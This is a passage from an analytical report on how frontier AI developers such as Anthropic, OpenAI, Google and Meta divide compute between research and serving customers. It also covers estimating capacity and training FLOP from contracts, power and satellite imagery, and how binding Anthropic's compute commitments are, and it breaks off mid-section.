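Sacra notes that the 58% ratio includes spending beyond the cost of serving customers and "does not establish a gross margin".

Higher prices also account for part of the third-quarter jump in compute spending. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If short-term compute costs 50% more, and Anthropic had none in the second quarter, then spending rose by 78% but the amount of compute rose by about 48%, close to the 47% rise in revenue.

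It is less clear why Anthropic needed so much compute at short notice. Customer demand is the more likely reason, because a company can plan its research more easily than it can predict its sales. But compute rented to meet demand can free other chips for research, so it may also help develop the next model.

### Google and Meta

Outsiders can't divide Google's or Meta's compute between research and customers without first guessing how much of the company's compute its AI lab uses.

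Since about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's share of each half separately. The cloud half includes chips that outside companies rent, but also most of the work that Google's Gemini models do for businesses. The other half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with advertising, search, maps and much else. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

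0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, and dividing that share between training and serving users is harder still. SemiAnalysis, in an estimate that Epoch AI cites, puts DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. If DeepMind's total were 46%, that would leave 6% for serving every Gemini user, which seems far too little. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if DeepMind's total is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

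Google's parent, Alphabet, reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research. But it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and may leave out research tied closely to a product. The amount isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's spending either. Google uses its own TPUs and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit, so Epoch AI thinks the same computing power may cost it less than half as much.

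Meta's split between research and customers is hard to estimate mainly because of the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. Capital spending also covers equipment unrelated to AI, so the AI lab's share of the chips can't be calculated from that statement. Epoch AI estimates that share at 33 to 80%. Recommender systems also use compute for both training and serving, so even a complete breakdown of Meta's compute by those two uses would provide little information about its lab.

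### Why industry-wide figures mislead

Even if inference takes about two-thirds of all AI compute worldwide, as is often claimed, that share doesn't describe frontier developers. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and xAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, but perhaps 16 million were running, assuming new chips take three months to install. On that basis, the five developers used 38% of the world's working AI compute. Their share was about half if installation took six months, because only about 12 million would have been running.

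The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller AI companies, users of open models, recommender systems, and work in fields such as robotics and biology. Much of it may have little to do with developing new models. If the five frontier developers used 40% of the world's compute and devoted half of that share to inference, everyone else would need to devote 78% of theirs for inference to make up two-thirds of the world total.

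Developers run inference for research as well as for customers, so a developer could devote two-thirds of its compute to inference and still use most of its total compute for R&D.

### Growth

Compute budgets are growing so fast that a developer can give research a smaller share each year and still spend more on it. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. If research got only a third of that, its budget would still be about as large as OpenAI's entire compute spending in 2025.

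Anthropic's compute spending started from a smaller base than OpenAI's and is growing faster. It was $2.5 billion in 2024, $6.8 billion in 2025, and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Computing power grows faster than spending because newer chips provide more of it per dollar. OpenAI's spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while its capacity in H100-equivalents more than quadrupled between the start and end of the year. Part of that gap arises because annual spending includes the months before the newest machines arrived.

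For now, the leading developers can grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach around 80% in five. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply, and a developer that wanted to expand research more quickly would have to take compute from its customers.

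### Serving that the accounts leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through cloud companies, but they account for these sales differently. When Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, it paid for the compute and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. OpenAI's compute figures therefore probably exclude this work. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

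Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud partners use to serve Claude and counts all the revenue as its own. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the partners' share under sales and marketing. Anthropic's compute figures include this serving, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10% of the company's compute in 2025.

The difference in counting methods is large enough to affect how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's serving would add 25% to OpenAI's compute. If it added the same proportion to OpenAI's 2025 compute bill, R&D would fall from 50% of the total to 40%. For 2024, it would fall from 74% to 59%. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's R&D share in 2025 was between 40% and 50%, compared with about 60% for Anthropic.

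Estimates of how much compute goes into running OpenAI's models should include Microsoft's share, but it makes more sense to leave it out when inferring OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

Free users also make the split harder to measure. Because they pay nothing, a company might record the cost of serving them as a direct cost of the product or as marketing. Epoch AI's figure of $2.7 billion for Anthropic's serving costs in 2025 includes only costs that reduced the gross margin, so it is too low if Anthropic recorded free use elsewhere. An additional $500 million in serving costs, for example, would reduce the R&D share from 60% to 56%. It is also unclear whether "serving customers" includes free users in the figures for the first half of 2026.

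Developers' staff also use the models, often to write code for the next model. The chips do the same work as they would for a paying programmer, but a company can reasonably count the cost as R&D. If researchers hand more of their work to AI agents, the R&D share will rise even if the mix of work on the chips stays the same. Even an outsider who could measure every chip in a data centre could not tell an employee's request from a customer's.

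### Dollars and operations

All these splits measure spending, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computation. Chips sit idle between experiments, and researchers lose time to failed jobs and debugging. Engineers take much more care to keep chips busy during a final run. Denain and Wu therefore warn that final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

The effect could be considerable. Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D spending and achieve 30% utilisation, while everything else averages 15%. Final runs would then perform 18% of the operations:

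(10 × 30) ÷ (10 × 30 + 90 × 15) ≈ 18%

They would still be a minority, but ignoring the difference would make an estimate of a model's training FLOP from a company's R&D budget wrong by almost a factor of two. Utilisation also differs between training and generating text, so equal spending on research and serving won't necessarily buy the same number of operations.

### Research that soon becomes a product

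A more basic objection is that R&D compute includes work on current models and those about to launch, as well as on distant future models. Denain and Wu match each company's spending to models it released only a quarter later, because companies pay for a final training run shortly before launch. Training MiniMax's Hailuo models, which brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, counted as R&D, as did OpenAI's work on updates to GPT-4o.

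The share of compute that goes to longer-term work depends heavily on the size of this near-term work. If $1 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 went to products already on sale or about to launch, longer-term work took 59% of all its compute. If $2.5 billion did, longer-term work took only 37%. The published accounts don't separate the two, and more detailed accounts might not either, because an experiment that improves next month's model can also shape one that is two years away.

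## What can be worked out from the size and timing of a contract?

An outsider can use the size of a contract to calculate the largest model a developer could train with the capacity, and how much customer revenue it would take to fill that capacity. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to find because companies often leave out the length of the contract, the type of chip or what their power figure includes.

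### Dollars to chips

A headline sum usually covers several years, so the calculation begins with the yearly payment. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay the cloud provider CoreWeave $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Dividing a yearly payment by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year (8,760 hours) gives a number of chips:

H100-equivalents = yearly payment ÷ (price per hour × 8,760)

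Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. Anthropic was then spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, enough to pay for roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour each.

The price is the least certain number in the formula. In mid-2025, three-year contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. If these are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, the deal provides about 280,000 H100-equivalents at $4.50 an hour each. A developer with $15 billion a year to spend could rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents at $1.45 an hour but only 380,000 at $4.50.

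Construction costs are a poor substitute for rental prices when estimating capacity from a contract's value. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $45 billion to use a 460-megawatt building that the cloud company Nscale plans in West Virginia. Dividing that sum by Epoch AI's construction cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt gives 1.2 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the building's capacity. Rent also has to cover financing, operation and the provider's profit.

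Dividing one company-wide total by another is risky too. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives the total value of Anthropic's recent contracts, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts the company's contracted capacity at 15 gigawatts. Dividing the two gives $34 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the rate Anthropic is paying Nscale. But the totals may well cover different deals, or different parts of the same deals, so the result isn't a usable price.

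### Power to chips

Power is a better starting point when a company discloses it, because outsiders know fairly well how much electricity each type of chip needs. An H100 and its share of the server use 1,275 watts. Network equipment and other machines in the building add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs 2,090 watts on the same basis, but has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. One megawatt of IT power therefore supports:

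- H100s: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100-equivalents
- GB200s: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total power capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures. It assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing for a delay for installation.

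| End of year | Power | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 500 (whole stock) |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,040 |

The last column shows newer chips replacing older ones in Nvidia's sales. The 2024 figure is close to what a megawatt of H100s provides, and the 2025 figure falls between the values for H100s and GB200s.

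Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Much of the uncertainty on the low side is about whether OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI thinks they most likely cover only IT power, but allows a 10% chance that they include overheads, in which case the total would be just over a million. Rounding matters more for the early years. A figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's capacity may have grown between sevenfold and thirteenfold in two years.

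Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute from its spending, as a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, very close to the power-based figure. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The Nscale contract allows the same kind of check because its price and power are public. If Anthropic fills the building with GB200s, it will have about 560,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the 460 megawatts is all IT power, or about 400,000 if that figure includes overheads of 40%. With 560,000, the $45 billion price works out to $1.85 an hour per H100-equivalent over five years. Over ten years it would be 92 cents, which is surprisingly cheap compared with the 2025 prices. An implausible hourly price suggests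 that the analyst has the term, the power or the chips wrong.

### Chips to a training run

The last step converts a stock of chips into the FLOP of the largest training run it could support:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation for 100 days, using the H100's 16-bit speed, give:

1,000,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

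That is about six times the compute used for Grok 4. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the answer by 10%, and several inputs are uncertain by far more than that.

| Change to the example | Result (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 6.0 |
| Utilisation of 15% | 1.3 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 4.3 |
| 60 days | 1.8 |
| 180 days | 5.4 |
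| Half the chips | 1.5 |
| Half the chips, 15% utilisation, 60 days | 0.4 |
| All the chips, 8-bit, 50% utilisation, 180 days | 15.4 |

The last two rows start from the same million H100-equivalents but differ fortyfold. Arithmetic format is the easiest input to get wrong. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice the 16-bit speed in the example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also says that, as far as the organisation knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. A true ceiling therefore requires the higher speed, though developers may not reach the same utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic.

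At the example's settings, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would support a training run of 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or between 3.7 and 6.5 × 10²⁷ across Epoch AI's range. A run that large would require OpenAI to stop serving customers and cancel every experiment for more than three months. Its past behaviour suggests a much smaller run. Final training runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. If they took 7% of a full year's computation at the end-2025 capacity, they would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, a quarter of the maximum for a single run.

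Even a cluster that a company builds for training can be much larger than the run it hosts. Meta assembled 100,000 H100 GPUs in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on them. The largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released.

The formula also assumes that all the chips can work on one model, so for pre-training the relevant number is how many chips are in the largest group with fast enough links. That group can span several sites. Google has linked data centres in Ohio, and others across Nebraska and Iowa, with large fibre-optic cables, according to The Information. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. That is well over twice what the Nscale building and OpenAI's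 entire 2024 stock would provide together, so a contract for one building is unlikely to reveal the size of a developer's biggest future run.

### The demand test

The training calculation says nothing about whether a developer has customers for the same chips. To find out how many it would need, divide the yearly cost of the contract by the share of revenue that the company spends on serving:

revenue needed = yearly cost of the contract ÷ serving cost as a share of revenue

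Suppose serving costs 16.5% of revenue, slightly below the 18% ceiling that Anthropic's accounts imply for the first half of 2026. A company that signed a contract for $30 billion a year and used it only for serving would need about $180 billion of additional revenue:

$30 billion ÷ 0.165 ≈ $180 billion

The analyst then compares this with the company's plausible growth. If the company is likely to add $100 billion of revenue, the new customers will need $16.5 billion of compute, leaving $13.5 billion a year unexplained.

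If the inputs are right, the remainder is the most compute that research could take. The company also needs spare chips for its busiest hours and for any free users whose cost it doesn't count as serving. Some of the new capacity may replace expiring leases or sit idle because customers didn't arrive. Compute is also largely interchangeable, so the company could give all the new chips to researchers and serve its new customers on old ones. The test therefore works better on a company's whole compute budget than on one contract.

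The serving share depends on prices, margins and efficiency, and OpenAI changed its prices and efficiency within weeks. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for the model GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. It also credited another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with helping engineers cut serving costs by 20%. The table applies changes of that size to all of a company's sales, with usage held constant.

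| Change | Serving share | Revenue needed to fill $30 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | $182 billion |
| Prices fall by 20% | 20.6% | $145 billion |
| Prices fall by 80% | 82.5% | $36 billion |
| Serving costs fall by 20% | 13.2% | $227 billion |
| Prices and serving costs both fall by 20% | 16.5% | $182 billion |
| New compute costs twice as much as old | 33.0% | $91 billion |
| Serving takes 60% of revenue, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025 | 60.0% | $50 billion |

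A company with thin margins can use all the compute in a large contract to serve fairly modest sales. If usage stays constant, more efficient serving leaves more of that compute for research, but usage rarely stays constant when prices fall. After an 80% price cut, customers have to use five times as much for revenue to stay the same, and that extra use can fill capacity that looked excessive a year earlier.

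The price of new compute strongly affects how much of it is left for research, as Anthropic's $15 billion-a-year lease of SpaceX's Colossus machines shows. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $12.3 billion, or $49 billion at a yearly rate. If serving customers costs 16.5% of revenue, serving the additional customers would cost about $8 billion a year. At Anthropic's usual price for compute, that would leave nearly half the lease for research. But Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for Colossus. If it pays twice its usual price per unit of compute, the same customers would need $16 billion of Colossus capacity, which is more than the whole lease. Shortly after signing, Anthropic raised the limits on how much customers could use Claude Code and its API (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which fits a need for serving capacity.

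Friar's figures allow a rougher test based on gigawatts. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the same ratio implies $120 billion of revenue. The gigawatts include research, so this assumes that OpenAI's split between research and serving and its revenue per unit of serving capacity both stay the same.

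Friar also argues that more compute in those years would have brought faster sales. Three data points, with both quantities tripling each year, aren't enough to show whether compute drove sales or sales paid for the compute. The ratio of sales to compute also isn't fixed across the industry. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than any company adds data centres.

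### Delivery dates and contract lengths

The demand test is most useful for capacity that arrives soon, because an analyst can estimate next quarter's revenue fairly well. For capacity due in three years, almost any answer is possible. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Filling a $30-billion-a-year contract with customer demand would take another $182 billion in annual revenue, which means growing about 54% a year for three years. That would be a sharp slowdown from 2026, but still extraordinary for a company of its size. An analyst who expects that growth can attribute the whole contract to serving customers, while one who expects half as much growth will find that demand leaves a large part of the capacity unexplained.

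Distant dates also make the number of chips harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with 237 megawatts of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects power there to increase by two-thirds and compute to increase four and a half times by the third quarter of 2028. A contract for a gigawatt in 2029 specifies the electricity fairly clearly, but the compute it provides, in H100-equivalents, depends on chips that may not yet be on sale.

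The compute in a contract is seldom all available on the announced start date. CoreWeave said that its capacity for Meta would come online in 2026. In the first quarter of that year, CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta was therefore paying at a yearly rate of at most $800 million, about a third of the full rate. An analyst who assumed full delivery on 1 January would have overstated Meta's new compute at least threefold.

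Contract length is only a limited guide to how a developer will use the compute. SiliconANGLE describes the Colossus agreement as a 180-day lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A short lease suits a company that needs capacity until its other sites open, but 180 days is also long enough for a 100-day training run. Adding years to a contract raises its total value but doesn't allow a larger training run, unless the developer is willing to wait years for one model.

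### Small sites now, gigawatt campuses later

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for data center sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) presents these sites as a source of capacity while much larger projects are under construction. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* (李), a Chinese account of the same news, cites CNBC's sources as saying that Anthropic had made approaches in Britain and northern Europe, that OpenAI was looking in northern Europe, and that there were also talks in the United States.

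A 25-megawatt site full of GB200s would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, it could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took, so no frontier developer would choose it for its next big pre-training run. At $1.90 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly the 2025 price plus the 30% rise that Epoch AI reported in May 2026, the site would rent for about $500 million a year. Used to serve customers, it would support about $3 billion of yearly revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was adding that much yearly revenue every two weeks.

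A contract's delivery speed is stronger evidence of immediate demand than its size. Jabez Tan of the firm Structure Research, whom 李 quotes, says that a few megawatts at a site that already has power are often easier to get than a large block in one place. Big projects also face local opposition, and land and electricity are scarce in much of Europe. Tan adds that small sites suit inference, though a developer could also use them for research. A company that wants any site it can switch on quickly evidently has a use for the chips now, whether for customers or for current research.

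Gigawatt campuses take much longer. The large facilities that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). In April, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already secured more than the 10 gigawatts it had planned to secure in the United States by 2029. It was running 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Much of the difference is capacity for models and products that didn't exist when OpenAI signed for it. The size and dates of these campuses can't show how OpenAI will divide their capacity between training and serving customers.

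A developer that seeks small sites and gigawatt campuses at the same time may not have changed its strategy, since the small sites can provide compute until the campuses open. Seeking both doesn't show how firmly it has promised to pay for each.

### Physical evidence of construction

Outsiders can check whether anyone is building the promised capacity. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements and local permits, then tracks them in satellite images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, show individual fans on the cooling equipment.

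Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to a site's computing power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each can remove from its type and the size of its fans, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Few estimates are that close, but Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause far larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft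 site in Wisconsin, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

Permits and power connections provide independent figures. Most large data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and these permits often list the number and power of the generators. Cleanview, which tracks data centres' power equipment, finds that permits often specify turbine models and capacities that press releases omit. Backup generators used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install too few to keep everything running. Analysts can also estimate a site's power capacity from its substation. In Memphis, they could compare a new substation at xAI's first Colossus site with a similar one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts.

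Combining such evidence narrows the range. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Physical evidence can also set a minimum for a company's total compute. At a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, Epoch AI found Amazon Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. This made it more credible that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in total at the end of 2025, an estimate that otherwise rested largely on a rival's memo.

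Satellite images are especially useful for spotting optimistic schedules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its site in Ajman. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A developer counting on such a site might have to train a model elsewhere or turn customers away if it were delayed by more than a year.

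This method works only for sites that analysts can find. Better Data Center Project could link between 5.9 and 9.6 of Anthropic's 15 contracted gigawatts to specific sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI compute (range 30% to 79%). Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, and a small data centre may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building. The 25-megawatt sites that developers want most urgently are therefore among the hardest to see. Observers who rely on satellite images will miss much of the capacity that companies are adding this year, even though they will notice the campuses planned for 2028.

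A complete building can also be empty. Chips may go uninstalled for months, and in early 2025 overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems after delivery. Drones with thermal cameras can help show that a site is running, but not whose software it is running. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative". Outside observers also can't tell whether a site is training a model or running one for users. The public knows that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, one of the most photographed data centres in the world, because OpenAI announced it.

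## How much of a headline commitment is binding?

Anthropic's $900.9 billion total includes both payments it would owe even if it switched off every chip and payments that depend on other companies first finding money, land or permits. Totals for OpenAI are even less binding, because some include unsigned plans. A commitment is better evidence of a developer's plans if the developer would lose a lot by abandoning it, so an outsider needs to know what kind of promise each figure represents.

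### Forms of commitment

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What the developer has promised | What it loses by walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | Nothing; an executive has named a target | Some credibility |
| Letter of intent | To negotiate, usually with no duty to sign | The time it spent negotiating |
| Option | Nothing yet; it has a right to buy later | Any fee it paid, and its place in the queue |
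| Framework with a ceiling | Terms for orders up to a maximum | Nothing on orders it hasn't placed |
| Contract conditional on financing or construction | To pay if the supplier meets the conditions | Nothing if the conditions fail, otherwise whatever the contract requires |
| Cancellable contract | To pay until its notice runs out | Payments during the notice period, plus any exit fee |
| Take-or-pay contract | A minimum sum, whether or not it uses the capacity | The unpaid part of the minimum |
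| Lease that has begun | Rent on chips or a building it already has | The remaining rent, less anything it earns by subletting |

A weak commitment can become binding. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion, the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, including roughly $35 billion to buy the TPUs that Anthropic leases. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so by early 2026 the plan had become a set of contracts financed by lenders.

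One deal can also contain several forms of commitment. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described the April agreement as $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts. The prospectus puts Anthropic's minimum payment at $110 billion, whereas 5 gigawatts is the maximum capacity. At that capacity, the minimum payment comes to $22 billion per gigawatt for ten years of use, well below Epoch AI's construction cost figure of $38 billion. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper to install than Nvidia's, but Anthropic will probably still either pay much more than the minimum or use much less than 5 gigawatts.

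### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts. The first column of figures below comes from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The other columns come from the version Anthropic published on 26 October and the amendment of 2 November.

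| Supplier and period | Draft | 26 October | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 to July 2033 | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon, May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft, November 2026 to mid-2033 | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | $276.2 billion |

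If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon over the decade, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion, subject to some adjustments. The Google agreement works the same way. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end its Amazon, Google or Microsoft agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can't end an agreement because demand for Claude has fallen. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

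Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads the minimums evenly over each contract and gets about $34 billion a year for the three suppliers combined. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimums commit it to keep buying at close to its present scale for most of a decade. They are weak evidence that it will grow. Because they are set in dollars, Anthropic is also largely free to choose between research and serving customers.

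A right to payment is also worth only as much as the buyer can pay, as Zinner points out. In an American bankruptcy, a company can reject contracts it no longer wants, leaving its suppliers to claim damages alongside its other creditors.

### Leases on chips and buildings

The largest single item in the draft was $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. Anthropic can postpone some of this rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes, a form of IOU, in place of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. A note for $1 billion of rent would grow in four years to:

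$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)¹⁶ ≈ $1.43 billion

The notes make the lease easier to afford in a bad year but no less binding. Adding the $42 billion to the lease total would overstate Anthropic's obligations, because that money pays rent the total already includes.

Anthropic is also leasing its own data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, partners provide and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. She puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The company buys very little itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and on 30 June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

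Leases that hadn't begun by 30 September made up an estimated $451.2 billion, or about half, of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). A signed lease can bind the tenant before it begins, but rent normally starts only when the landlord hands over the building or the chips. If the landlord never delivers, the tenant may owe nothing.

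Anthropic says it secures data-centre capacity early and defers its commitments to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A long building lease under this plan is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects to need a lot of power, but we can infer little from it about which chips the company will install.

Outsiders can't reliably work out how many chips these sums cover, even from the published contracts. Rijo reports that Anthropic released several of its agreements with the prospectus but blacked out the price of each group of chips and the amounts of capacity on which Amazon's financing depends.

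### The conditional $213.8 billion

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion of its commitments, then 24% of the total, came with termination rights that it or a supplier could already use, or with conditions that had to be met before the arrangement began. The conditions include a supplier's ability to obtain financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Cape Fear Advisors picks out three examples:

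- The agreement with AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia, depends on pricing, financing and other terms.
- Nscale has to make its best efforts to find financing for the capacity it has promised.
- Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud provider, shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

Nscale and Lambda have to satisfy those conditions, and Anthropic can't use that clause to drop the Lambda deal just because its own plans have changed. This conditional capacity is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic wants but much weaker evidence of what it will get. Capacity that Anthropic may cancel at will is weaker evidence of its intentions, and the $213.8 billion includes both kinds.

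Anthropic's near-term payments are much firmer than its later ones. It expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September, and only $4.3 billion of that was conditional or terminable. Almost all of its conditional or terminable payments are due later.

Anthropic could also avoid some of the other $681.6 billion. Its agreements with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion, let either side give notice from early 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, they would cost far more than $4.3 billion in the coming year, so the $213.8 billion must leave out at least some of these payments. AIStockWire's list of AI compute contracts includes $671.5 billion for Anthropic and counts data-centre leases separately. It marks $441.7 billion of that total as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

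### Why the press totals differed

Anthropic's reported commitments rose from about $518 billion in late September to about $900 billion in mid-November. Anthropic signed more contracts in between, but much of the difference comes from what each total included.

Reuters' figure covered six partners. The individual amounts, in billions, reproduce it almost exactly:

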